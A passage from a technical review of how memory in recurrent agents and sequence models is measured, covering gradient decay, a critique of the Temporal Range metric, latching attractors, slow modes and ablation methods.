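with both sums running from j = 0. That is 9 steps at a = 0.9 and 99 steps at a = 0.99. A cut-off gives a different picture of the same unit: the weight falls below 1% after 44 steps at a = 0.9 and after 459 at a = 0.99. The mean also hides the shape of the weights. An agent with half its sensitivity on the present observation and half on the one from 18 steps ago has a mean lag of 9 too.

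### Gradients in training and gradients in a trained agent

Researchers first studied gradient decay because it made networks hard to train. The standard training algorithm, backpropagation through time, computes the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights by sending error signals back through the same J matrices. In one of Hochreiter's comparisons, networks had to predict the last symbol of a string, which depended on the first. An older training method succeeded in at most 78% of runs when the delay was 4 steps and in none when it was 10. LSTM networks succeeded in every run with a delay of 100 steps. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) addressed the opposite problem, exploding gradients, by capping their size during training.

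To measure a trained agent's memory, the researcher holds the weights fixed and differentiates the output with respect to past observations, whereas training differentiates the error with respect to the weights. The same product appears in both calculations, but it means something different in each.

*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a network can learn despite severe gradient decay. In one task, the network tracked the state of a simple machine with fixed rules and was given the correct answer at every step. Almost none of the error signal from the last predictions survived about 895 positions back, but the network still learned the task because nearby errors were enough to teach it a rule that applied everywhere. In another task, the network had to store pairs of symbols and look them up later. There 82% of the signal's size survived, and accuracy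 was 96.3% with the distant part of the gradient and 0.6% without it. A third task combined the two, with new rules for the machine in every example. The signal arrived at 105% of its original size, but distant paths contributed much less to the weight gradient than in the lookup task.

Training can also be difficult when gradients neither vanish nor explode. Zucchet and Orvieto point out that a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a longer memory accumulates the effects of a weight change over more steps. For the linear unit with independent inputs of variance 1, they find that

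E[(dx_t/da)²] = (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³

This measure of sensitivity to a is about 264 at a = 0.9 and 251,000 at a = 0.99. It grows about 950-fold, while the mean lag grows 11-fold. A small error in a therefore has a much larger effect in the unit with the longer memory, even though its dynamics are stable.

*When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) notes that gradients measured during training also describe the agent only at the time of measurement. To find out what a finished agent is sensitive to, we have to compute its gradients after training.

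### Temporal Range

In December 2025, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues proposed a way to do this that reduces all the Jacobians in a stretch of an episode to one number, which they call Temporal Range. Take a window of T steps. For each observation o_t, average the size of its effect on all later outputs in the window:

w_t = (1/(T−t)) · Σ_(s=t+1…T) ‖∂y_s/∂o_t‖

Then use these weights to average the distance from each observation to the end of the window:

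ρ̂ = Σ_t w_t·(T−t) / Σ_t w_t

The bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The software that trains networks can compute all the derivatives automatically, and the simulator doesn't have to be differentiable.

The formula rests on a small set of axioms. Consider a linear agent with a single output at step T, y = Σ_t B_t·o_t. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require three things of an unnormalised score:

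- If the output depends on one observation from k steps ago, through a matrix B, the score is k·‖B‖.
- If two maps depend on different steps, the score of their sum is the sum of their scores.
- Multiplying a map by α multiplies its score by |α|.

Any linear map is a sum of maps that each depend on one step, so we can score each piece with the first rule and add the scores with the second. The only possible result is Σ_t ‖B_t‖·(T−t). For the normalised score, a map that depends on one observation from k steps ago must score k, and a combination of maps must score the average of their scores, weighted by their sizes. The normalised score is therefore the same sum divided by Σ_t ‖B_t‖, and it doesn't change with the units of the inputs or outputs. For a nonlinear agent, we replace the matrices B_t with the derivatives.

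These axioms adapt earlier ones from *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025). Graph neural networks operate on points joined by links, and distance along the links corresponds to lag.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps per task with four kinds of network: a GRU, an LSTM, LEM (Long Expressive Memory, a recurrent network designed to keep gradients stable over long periods) and LinOSS (a linear oscillatory state-space model). The table gives each agent's Temporal Range in steps, with its normalised score on the task in brackets.

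| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (0.99) | 1.9 (1.00) | 9.6 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.91) |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (0.89) | 4.4 (1.00) | 13.7 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.80) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 (0.53) | 9.8 (0.49) | 15.3 (0.41) | 14.2 (0.47) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (0.54) | 3.7 (0.36) | 12.5 (1.00) | 21.2 (0.91) |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) |
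| Copy-3 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) |

The range rises with k for LEM and LinOSS, and it mostly rises for the GRU too. It also rises for every network when CartPole hides the positions, although the increase for LinOSS is tiny. But a long range doesn't mean that an agent has learned the task. On Copy-3, the LSTM had the longest range of the four networks, 17.3, but the lowest score.

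Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list several limits of the measure. It is local, because it describes small changes around one recorded episode, and it depends on how the researcher preprocesses the observations and measures the size of a matrix. Slowly decaying components of a network's state can also raise the measured range without improving performance. They add that an agent's value estimator often has a longer range than its policy, so the result depends on which output is measured.

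When a policy's gradients are unavailable, they suggest training a small LEM agent on the same task and measuring its range instead. But in their own CartPole results, the LEM agent had a range of 9.9 and the GRU agent 1.9, so this substitute would have overestimated the GRU agent's range by a factor of about five.

### Does a perfect copier get the right score?

In Copy-k the correct lag is k, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that Temporal Range equals k exactly. But their proof assumes that the agent copies only at the last step of the window and outputs zero before that. A real Copy-k agent produces an answer at every step, and the formula then measures lag from the end of the window instead of from the output that depends on the observation. If the window has T = 32 steps and the output at step s = 6 depends on the observation at step t = 5, the true lag is s − t = 1, but the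 formula uses T − t = 27.

We can work out from the published formula how much this matters. Suppose each output depends on the observation k steps earlier, always with strength c, and on no other past observation. Then observation t affects only one later output, at step t + k, provided that this step falls inside the window. The average over later outputs therefore gives

w_t = c/(T−t) for t ≤ T − k, and w_t = 0 after that

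In the numerator, multiplying by T − t leaves c for each of the T − k observations. The denominator adds up c/(T−t), and c cancels:

ρ̂ = (T − k) / (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/(T−1))

This is the harmonic mean of the whole numbers from k to T − 1. The experiments used T = 32, so a perfect Copy-1 agent would score 31/4.03 = 7.7 instead of 1.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried replacing the average over later outputs with the maximum. For a perfect copier, this makes w_t equal to c for every t up to T − k, so the score is the unweighted mean of the integers from k to T − 1, which is (T − 1 + k)/2. For k = 1, the score is 16. The next table compares these calculations with the lowest and highest values reported for the four networks. The error is the average distance between the score and k.

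| k | Perfect copier | Reported scores | Perfect copier's error | Reported errors | Perfect copier, maximum | Reported, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.4–12.3 | 6.7 | 7.4–11.3 | 16.0 | 15.5–16.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 7.9–17.3 | 8.5 | 4.9–14.3 | 17.0 | 15.4–18.9 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 10.5–17.3 | 8.9 | 5.5–12.3 | 18.0 | 15.8–18.8 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 12.2–16.7 | 8.4 | 2.3–6.7 | 20.5 | 17.4–18.1 |

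None of the four networks copied well on Copy-10, and an agent that copied perfectly would have a larger error than any of them. The GRU had the smallest error in the study, 2.3 steps, but it scored only 0.47 on the task, so its small error is not good evidence of calibration. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the overestimates for LEM and LinOSS to slow components in their states. These may contribute, but on Copy-1 the formula alone would produce 6.7 of LEM's 9.7 steps of error.

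The same algebra applies to any agent whose sensitivity depends only on the lag. Its score is a weighted average of the harmonic means for the lags it uses, so if it is sensitive to the past at all, it can't score below 7.7. The score also compresses differences between agents. Linear units with a = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have true mean lags of 2, 10 and 100 steps, excluding the present input as Temporal Range does, but over a 32-step window they would score about 9.0, 12.9 and 15.6.

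The GRU's scores of 1.9, 3.7 and 4.4 lie well below that floor. Its sensitivity may have been much greater near the end of the window than at the start, or the software may have computed something other than the published formula. Either way, these scores don't show that the GRU looked back about two to four steps.

The calculation also shows why scores from the version with the maximum barely differ between tasks. If an agent has the same sensitivities at every step and its strongest dependence on the past is on the previous observation, it will score exactly 16, however far back its other dependences extend. On CartPole, the four networks scored between 16.0 and 16.4.

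Because Temporal Range leaves out the present observation, an agent that depends on the previous observation a thousand times less than on the present one gets the same score as an agent that depends on both equally. Temporal Range measures how past influence is spread over time but not how much of it there is, so a long range on CartPole may come from a very weak dependence.

Bamberger and colleagues avoid the error in distance. They calculate a range for each output separately, using the distance between that output and each input, and average over outputs afterwards. In terms of time, this means computing

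ρ̂_s = Σ_(t≤s) ‖∂y_s/∂o_t‖·(s−t) / Σ_(t≤s) ‖∂y_s/∂o_t‖

for each step s and then taking the mean. A perfect copier that ignores the present observation would score exactly k at every step after the first k. This version includes the present observation at lag 0, so a weak dependence on the past yields a low score. For the linear unit, it gives a/(1−a) once the record is long enough.

### Where ranges and window ablations disagree

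Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their ranges against behaviour using window ablation. At every step, they rebuilt the agent's hidden state from only its last m observations, with m set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They concluded that performance recovers once m exceeds the Temporal Range.

In the Copy-k tasks, the best window length is closer to the number of observations the task requires than to the range. An agent needs k + 1 observations, so the shortest sufficient windows among those tested are 2, 4, 8 and 16 for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. The shortest sufficient window was best in 12 of the 16 combinations of network and task, and a longer one was best in the other four. On Copy-1, the GRU did best with the two observations the task requires, although its range was 8.4.

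On Repeat First, the two methods give opposite results for the LEM agent. Its range was 17.8, but it performed best when it had only the current observation. An agent can copy the first symbol from its own previous answer, and Morad and colleagues, who designed the task, count the previous action as part of the current observation. If Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept that convention, the current observation already contained the answer, so the ablation did not remove it.

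On CartPole, the LSTM had a range of 9.6 but performed best with a window of one observation, while LinOSS had a range of 12.4 and performed best with a window of 64. The GRU achieved the top score with every window. The paper's text puts LEM's range at about 3, but its table lists 9.9. The text also reports that cutting the window to one observation hurt performance, but the tables show no such drop for the GRU or the LSTM.

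Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested using the range to choose a window. They measured the range of small LEM agents, then ran larger ones with a window one step longer than that range, rounded up, and again with a window about half as long.

| Task | Normal running | Range-based window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Copy-3 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
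| Copy-10 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

For Copy-10, the windows were 18 and 9 steps. The task requires 11, so the longer window had to be sufficient and the shorter one had to fail. A range of 11 would have passed the same test. In two of the three tasks, the windowed agents also did far better than the same agents running normally. Rebuilding the state evidently changed how they worked, perhaps by removing harmful old information, so the test doesn't show how much history they normally use.

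An agent can be sensitive to past inputs that it has no use for, which would explain part of the disagreement. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) looked for this in ten video games, each with a fully visible version and a version that hid some information. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory and differentiated the estimated value of each action at the end of an episode with respect to every earlier frame. They then calculated each frame's share of the total sensitivity. Because they used a single output time, they didn't have to choose which distance to use.

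In the fully visible games, past frames add nothing to the current one. Yet for every type of memory and in every game, a significant share of the sensitivity fell on the first two-thirds of the episode, even though the networks had a direct connection that let them bypass their memory. Adding noise to one old frame or shuffling the first few frames could change an agent's preferred action much later, which confirmed that the sensitivity was real. So when an agent has a long range on a fully visible task, old observations may be affecting its choices, with no benefit and sometimes to its harm.

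### Frozen and full derivatives in transformers

In a transformer, the output of one attention layer is a weighted average of the stored values v_s:

y_t = Σ_s w_(t,s)·v_s

*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026), a paper on an architecture that puts attention inside a recurrent loop, separates two kinds of Jacobian. This distinction clarifies what the attention weights w_(t,s) would measure if they were read as showing how far back the model uses information.

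A fixed-routing Jacobian freezes the attention pattern and asks how the output would change if a stored value changed. The answer is just the attention weight:

∂y_t/∂v_s = w_(t,s)·I

where I is the identity matrix. An end-to-end Jacobian asks how the output would change if the past input x_s itself changed. That input determines both the value v_s = W_V·x_s and the key k_s = W_K·x_s, so changing it alters the attention pattern as well. For a past position s, differentiating the softmax gives

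∂y_t/∂x_s = w_(t,s)·[ W_V + (v_s − y_t)·(q_tᵀ·W_K)/√d ]

The frozen calculation captures the first term. The second term is the effect of attending more or less to position s. It is large when the value there differs from the present output and the query responds strongly to the key.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the full and frozen sensitivities can differ. Let position s have an attention weight of 0.5, let v_s − y_t = 1, and let W_V = 1. If q_t·W_K/√d is 10, the full sensitivity is 0.5 × (1 + 10) = 5.5, eleven times the frozen sensitivity of 0.5. If it is −1, the two terms cancel and the full sensitivity is zero, even though the position receives half of the attention.

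Even the full derivative of one layer leaves out how information moves between layers. Suppose the first layer copies information from position 1 to position 5, and in the second layer position 9 attends only to position 5. The second layer's attention weights suggest a lag of 4, but the information came from 8 steps back. Attention weights also omit the size of the stored values, the layers between attention steps, and the direct connections that carry a position's own state upward. Including all of this requires differentiating the final output with respect to the original input through the whole network.

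In Mamba, where the routing also depends on the input, each coordinate of the state shrinks between steps τ and t by the factor

exp(−λ·(Δ_(τ+1) + … + Δ_t))

where λ is a fixed rate and the input at each step sets Δ. If λ = 1 and every Δ is 0.1, the factor after 100 steps is 0.00005, but if every Δ is 0.001, it is 0.90. A frozen derivative treats the Δ values as constants. The full derivative also includes the way a past input changed its own Δ and therefore how much of the older state survived that step. Horbatko proves that under mild conditions the full derivative of one Mamba layer is still at most a constant times this exponential factor.

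Attention weakens old inputs in a different way, which Horbatko calls dilution. If all the scores are similar, each of 1,000 visible positions receives a weight of about 0.001, whether it is one step back or 999. The first observation in an episode loses influence as the episode grows, as does every other position, because they share a fixed total. This influence falls as one over the number of visible positions, which is much slower than exponential decay. Sessa's recurrent loop adds many indirect routes from each old input to the present. Horbatko proves that, under similar conditions, influence in Sessa can fall as one over the lag raised to a power between 0 and 1, which is slower still.

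Both kinds of derivative describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose a past position's score is 10 below that of the only other position. Its attention weight is then about 0.00005, and both derivatives are close to zero unless the values or keys are very large. But replacing the input at that position with one that scores 10 above the other position would give it almost all of the attention weight and could change the output completely.

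## Memories that gradients do not see

A vanishing gradient means that a small change to an old input would make no difference now, but a large change still might. For example, whether someone pressed a light switch an hour ago affects the lamp, but how hard they pressed it does not. Recurrent networks can store information in the same way, and gradients then don't reveal the memories that last longest.

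### The latching argument

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used "latching" to mean the long-term storage of definite bits in a network's state. They wanted a network that could hold information for any length of time, resist noise in later inputs, and be trained in reasonable time. They showed that meeting the first two requirements makes the third hard to meet by gradient descent.

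A bit can be read from the hidden state by dividing the possible states into two regions and checking which one the state is in. The bit survives only if the state stays in its region when nothing new happens. What keeps it there is an attractor, a state or set of states that the network's update maps onto itself and that nearby states approach. All the states that end up there form its basin of attraction, so a network with two attractors has two basins and can store one bit.

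The next premise is that storage robust to noise needs updates that shrink differences between states. If an update stretches distances around the current state, a small disturbance grows and may carry the state into the wrong basin. If every update instead shrinks distances by a factor λ below 1, a displacement of at most d becomes at most λ·d after the next update. As long as each step then adds noise of at most (1 − λ)·d, the state stays within d of its noise-free path.

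When each update shrinks differences by the factor λ, the derivative after j updates is at most λ^j, so the gradient decays. A slight change to the stored cue has the same effect on the network as noise, so the dynamics that remove noise also remove the gradient.

The theorems apply to hyperbolic attractors, where the Jacobian's eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1. They do not cover memories in which small differences between states neither shrink nor grow. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) explains that a network needs this kind of memory to store a continuous quantity, such as a position. The network must have a continuous set of resting states and be free to move along it. The derivative along that set stays at 1, so the memory shows up in gradients, but noise in the same direction accumulates. An LSTM cell with its forget gate at 1 also works this way and relies on a closed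 input gate to keep noise out.

*Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* (2025), which draws on more than 40,000 trained networks, concludes that trained networks can learn dynamics other than hyperbolic attractors. A network with a long memory therefore may or may not have a vanishing gradient, so a researcher can't conclude from a vanishing gradient that a network has no memory.

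### A latch made from one unit

Bengio and colleagues illustrated the argument with a single neuron that feeds back into itself. With a feedback weight of 2, its equation is

h_t = tanh(2·h_(t-1) + x_t)

The state starts at h = 0 and receives a cue of +2 for one step, followed by inputs of zero. It jumps to tanh(2) = 0.964, then settles at 0.957, where h = tanh(2h), and stays there indefinitely. A cue of −2 makes it settle at −0.957 instead.

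The derivative of one state with respect to the previous one is 2·(1 − h_t²), which is about 0.17 at either resting state. The product of these derivatives over ten steps is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. When the cue arrives, the derivative of the state with respect to it is only 0.07, so the full gradient with respect to the cue is about 10⁻⁹ after ten steps. After 1,000 steps, a computer rounds it to zero. Yet changing the cue from +2 to −2 still moves the state from 0.957 to −0.957, however many steps have passed.

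The gradient of the linear unit x_t = 0.17·x_(t-1) + z_t shrinks by the same factor per step as the previous unit's. For both units, the average lag weighted by gradient size, as in a per-output version of Temporal Range, is about 0.2 steps. But the previous unit never forgets its cue, while in the linear unit a cue of 2 shrinks to about 0.00000004 after ten steps.

A stronger latch has an even smaller gradient. For each feedback weight, the table lists the largest steady opposing input that does not change the state's sign.

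| Feedback weight | Resting states | Largest opposing input | Derivative, one step | Derivative, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At a weight of 1 or below, the only resting state is zero and the unit forgets its cue.

### A trained network that relies on evidence its gradients miss

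Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared gradients with evidence whose position they knew. They trained LSTMs to sort 100-step sequences of noise into two classes that differed only during a known stretch. When that stretch ran from step 30 to step 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, but its gradient map had an overlap of 0.000 with the informative inputs. The overlap score also falls when gradients are small everywhere, so it exaggerates the mismatch. (When the informative stretch came in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was close to chance, so its gradients there say nothing about hidden memories.)

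Their test on brain scans avoids the problem of scale because it uses only how the gradients rank the inputs. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from a scan that covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance. Even so, more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs picked out by the gradients of a second network, which had a direct path to earlier steps, cut the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM evidently relied on earlier evidence that its own gradients ranked too low. The experiment doesn't show whether the LSTM stored that evidence in a latch.

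### Bistable agents in million-step mazes

*On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bakija, De Geeter and colleagues, 2026) studied latches in trained agents. An agent sees a cue σ, then waits through an idle phase that gives no further information about σ, and at step T must take an action that depends on σ. The agent has temporal horizon generalization if the same policy is optimal for every T.

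In the simplest case, the observation and action stay constant during the idle phase, so each step applies the same map U to the hidden state. Let ρ(h) be whatever the policy reads from the state in order to decide. Bakija and colleagues show that an optimal policy generalizes to every horizon if and only if two conditions hold:

- ρ(U(h)) = ρ(h), so waiting doesn't change what the policy reads;
- ρ differs between the states that different cues produce.

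A network is monostable if every starting state converges to the same resting state h*. For such a network the first condition gives

ρ(h) = ρ(U(h)) = ρ(U²(h)) = …

and if ρ is continuous, these values approach ρ(h*). They are all equal, so ρ(h) = ρ(h*) for every starting state. The policy then reads the same thing after every cue, which breaks the second condition.

Bakija and colleagues say that the result holds without continuity because converging paths eventually share a state, but paths can converge without ever meeting. For example, an agent might have a unit that halves its state at every step, and turn left or right according to the state's sign. With a cue of ±1 and exact arithmetic, this monostable agent turns correctly after any delay. In single-precision arithmetic, the state reaches zero after 150 steps, and noise would hide the sign sooner. The proof therefore applies only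 to policies that depend continuously on the state, including random policies whose probabilities vary smoothly with it. For other policies, finite precision and noise impose the limit in practice.

A multistable network has at least two attractors with separate basins. It can generalize to every horizon if each cue puts the state in the right basin, changing observations during the idle phase do not push it out, and the policy depends only on which basin the state is in. GRUs can be multistable, but linear state-space models cannot. With a constant input, a stable linear update converges to the same resting state whatever the network stored before. The same is true of simplified gated networks such as minGRU, whose gates depend only on the input.

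Bakija and colleagues trained 90 agents on T-mazes of length 1 to 3 and 90 on mazes of length 100. The agents were GRUs and two related designs, each with five recurrent units. To test whether an agent was bistable, the researchers started it from each of the two states that the cues produced, fed it the corridor observation many times, and checked whether the two runs ended in the same state.

None of the monostable agents trained on short mazes could solve a maze of length 100, but most of the bistable ones could. In tests on mazes up to a million steps long, the bistable agents kept their performance and the monostable ones fell to chance. It is unclear how many of the 90 agents were bistable, because the paper's text gives 57 and a figure legend adds up to 73. This discrepancy affects the success rate of bistable agents, but not the finding that no monostable agent succeeded.

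Training on long mazes produced fewer bistable agents, 36 out of 90. Some agents solved the 100-step maze with a memory that faded slowly enough to last until the end, but they failed in longer mazes. Bistable agents trained at length 100 could still use the cue in longer mazes, even after a million steps, but often failed in shorter ones, such as those with ten steps, because they reached the junction before their states had settled.

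These results also suggest that training can find a latch in a maze of length 3, which is too short for gradients to vanish as they do over many steps. Bengio and colleagues noted in 1994 that a network quickly reaches the right region of weights if it is trained on short sequences first.

Bakija and colleagues did not measure gradients, but the latching argument implies that, after 100 steps, an agent with a slowly fading memory should be more sensitive to the cue than one whose state has settled in a basin. Ranking the two by gradient would then place the agent that is about to forget the cue above the one that can remember it for a million steps.

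Bakija and colleagues compared minGRU, whose memory can only fade, with the bistable memory recurrent unit (BMRU), whose state can only latch. A BMRU keeps its state until an input exceeds a threshold, then switches at once to a fixed positive or negative value. The derivative of its state with respect to the cue is zero at every lag, except exactly at a threshold, where it is undefined. BMRU agents that learned the T-maze task generalized to every maze length, including shorter ones. A minGRU with four layers of 128 units did far worse than a BMRU with five units.

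A harder task, in which the agent goes through a series of mazes, favoured a mixture of minGRU and BMRU units. The agent receives a table of directions at the start and, at each maze, an index to the entry it should use. It must remember the table throughout but replace the index every few steps. After training on series of 1 to 20 mazes, minGRU did better than BMRU on series of up to 100, but at 10,000 mazes it fell to chance while BMRU stayed above chance. A network with half its units of each type beat both on long series, and some of these agents remained almost optimal at 10,000 mazes. Transient dynamics, meaning the changes a state goes through before it settles, evidently helped the agents handle the frequently changing index.

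### Slow modes

Gradients can also suggest a long memory where the agent's decisions use none. A slow mode is a component of the hidden state that fades very gradually. Suppose an agent receives inputs z of +1 or −1, maintains a slow component

m_t = 0.99·m_(t-1) + z_t

and moves right when s_t = 5·z_t + 0.02·m_t is positive. All the past inputs together contribute at most 1.98 to the score, while the present input contributes 5.02, so the past can never change the action. But the average lag weighted by gradient size is 28 steps, compared with 0.2 for the latch.

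Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute some of the long ranges they found to slow modes, which they regard as possibly unnecessary but harmless on nearly fully observable tasks. However, results from the fully visible games that Wang, He and colleagues tested show that sensitivity to old observations can be harmful.

Slow modes can also be useful. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio gave networks units that worked on several time scales, so that information could cross a long gap in fewer updates. Networks with more time scales made fewer errors on a task that required remembering a pattern from the first three steps of sequences of up to 100 steps. Finding a slow mode therefore doesn't show whether the agent needs it.

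Mistaking a latch for a short memory can do more harm than overrating a slow mode. If a researcher uses Temporal Range to choose a context window, a slow mode may make the window longer than necessary, but a latch could make it only one or two observations long. Rebuilding the state from such a short window would erase the cue.

### What the alternatives restore

The table shows several measures, taken ten steps after the input, for the latch with a cue of +2 and the slow-mode agent with an input of +1. We assume that the latch agent acts on the sign of h.

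| Measure | Latch | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 |
| Change in output when the input's sign is reversed | 1.915 | 0.036 |
| Change in action when the input's sign is reversed | yes | no |
| Gradient integrated between the two input values | 1.915 | 0.036 |

**Finite changes.** Changing the input by a realistic amount and running the network again reveals the latched memory if the change is large enough. Replacing a cue of +2 with +0.5 still leaves the state at 0.957, so the test shows no effect. The result is also zero, correctly, if a later input has overwritten the memory. Recording both the agent's output and its action shows when a slow mode changes the output slightly but leaves the action the same.

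To train with finite changes, Bengio and colleagues replaced the tanh unit with one that outputs only −1 or +1, and sent back a "pseudo-gradient" based on the change needed to flip its output. This signal doesn't vanish around a feedback loop. They compared six training methods on the parity problem, in which the network had to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. Only the pseudo-gradient method and simulated annealing, a much slower random search, could solve it.

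**Gradients integrated along a path.** Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mention integrated gradients as a complement to their own measure. The method moves the input from a baseline value x′ to its actual value x and adds up the gradients along the way:

(x − x′) · ∫ ∂y/∂x at x′ + α·(x − x′) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

For a single input, the integral is exactly y(x) − y(x′), so it recovers the latch's full effect of 1.915, but subtracting the outputs of two ordinary runs gives the same answer. The integral is more useful when many inputs change together, because it divides the total effect among them. It doesn't correct for slow modes, because the score there is linear and the gradient is the same everywhere on the path.

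The integral is difficult to compute for a latch because, after ten steps, almost all of the gradient lies in a spike about 0.002 wide around a cue of zero, where the slope reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Programs approximate the integral by sampling the gradient at points along the path. Dividing the path from −2 to +2 into 50 equal parts and sampling the midpoint of each gives about 0.0003. With 51 parts, one midpoint falls on the spike and the result is about 80. The correct answer is 1.915, so anyone using this method should check that the contributions add up to the actual change in output.

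Gradients become informative again close to the boundary between two basins, where a small change in the cue decides which one the state enters. For this latch, starting from zero, the boundary is at a cue of zero, and the region with large gradients around it halves in width with each step of lag. The cue must be within about 0.001 of the boundary at lag 10 and within about a billionth at lag 30, so ordinary episodes will almost never contain such a cue. It is easier to find the boundary by bisection, which runs the network with a cue halfway between two that lead to different basins, then repeats this on the half that still contains the boundary. This gives the smallest change to the cue that would alter the memory.

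With slow modes, the relevant boundary is the one between actions. In the example, when the present input is +1, the score is at least 3.04 whatever the past inputs were. The past can't change the choice of action because its largest possible effect is smaller than the distance to that boundary.

Bakija and colleagues checked for bistability without using gradients or choosing a lag. They let the network's state settle, then divided the number of distinct final states by the number of cues tested. With two cues, the result is 1 if the network keeps them apart and ½ if it doesn't. The test requires a fixed idle input and can run for only a finite number of steps. A linear unit with a multiplier of 0.999999 decays so slowly that it still retains 99.9% of its cue after 1,000 steps, so a short test could wrongly count it as bistable.

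## Removing or replacing the past

Reversing the latch's cue and rerunning the network is a simple example of ablation. In an ablation, an experimenter removes or replaces some of the information available to an agent and records what changes. Unlike gradients, an ablation can reveal a latch, and unlike Memory Lens, it can distinguish two agents that behave identically but read different copies of the same information. The result depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the past and how they measure the change.

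### What each kind of ablation tests

| Ablation | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation (window ablation) | At every step, rebuilds the hidden state from only the last m observations | Are the last m observations enough for the agent to behave as usual? |
| Zeroing | Sets chosen old inputs to zero | Does the agent act differently when those inputs are blank? |
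| Shuffling | Puts old inputs in a random order | Does the order of past events matter to the agent? |
| Substitution | Replaces old observations with some from another episode | Does the content of the past matter, or only that there was one? |
| Reset | Returns the hidden state to its starting value once, then lets the agent continue | What does the agent lose by forgetting everything now, and does it recover? |
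| Transplant | Gives the agent the hidden state from another run | Does the content of the state steer behaviour? |

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A linear unit with a = 1 keeps a running total of all its inputs, so shuffling the past inputs doesn't change the total, but substituting other inputs would.

Setting past inputs to zero is the easiest ablation to run, but the results are often the hardest to interpret. For the linear unit, an input of zero adds nothing. In Bakker's T-maze, however, every observation is a three-digit code and 000 never occurs, so training gives the network no particular response to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which ablates internal parts of language models, also notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Replacing the cue with an average doesn't solve the problem here, because the average of the cues 011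 and 110 is (½, 1, ½), which never occurs either.

Truncation also removes information that substitution preserves. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with one from another input deletes only the information that varies between inputs. If an agent counts its steps, substituting observations from the same steps of another episode leaves the count intact, but truncation disrupts it.

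In a purely recurrent agent, resetting the state just before the last m observations has the same effect on the current action as truncating the history to those observations. After a single reset, the agent accumulates history again, whereas a window ablation limits it to the most recent m observations throughout the episode.

Transplants work only between runs of the same trained network, because the same values may have different effects in a network with different weights. Kapturowski and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem in training, where an agent's saved hidden states become outdated as its weights change.

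### Choices that set the horizon

**The outcome.** Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, compare a language model's predictions with and without the start of a text. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, is

EffRem_T(t) = ½ · Σ_v |q(v | x_0, …, x_T) − q(v | x_t, …, x_T)|

where q(v | …) is the probability that the next token is v. It is 0 if removing everything before position t makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions don't overlap at all. The same formula works for an agent if v ranges over actions.

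Researchers can also compare the agent's return, which is its total reward, or a language model's loss, which is its prediction error. These show whether the past helps, whereas a change in action probabilities shows only that the past affects behaviour. A small change in action probabilities can come with a large change in return. In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor, an agent that loses the cue and guesses changes its action probabilities at one decision out of 51. The average distance between the two sets of probabilities is then only about 0.01, but the average return falls from 4 to 1.95. Return can also stay the same when behaviour changes, because two different actions may earn the same reward, and it can rise when the past is removed if the past was doing harm.

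To get a memory horizon from a window ablation, we choose a tolerance and find the smallest window such that it and every longer window keep the outcome within that tolerance of the full-history result. The horizon is the length of that window minus one. The window length equals Ni and colleagues' policy memory length if the outcome is the action distribution, the tolerance is zero, and the condition must hold for every history.

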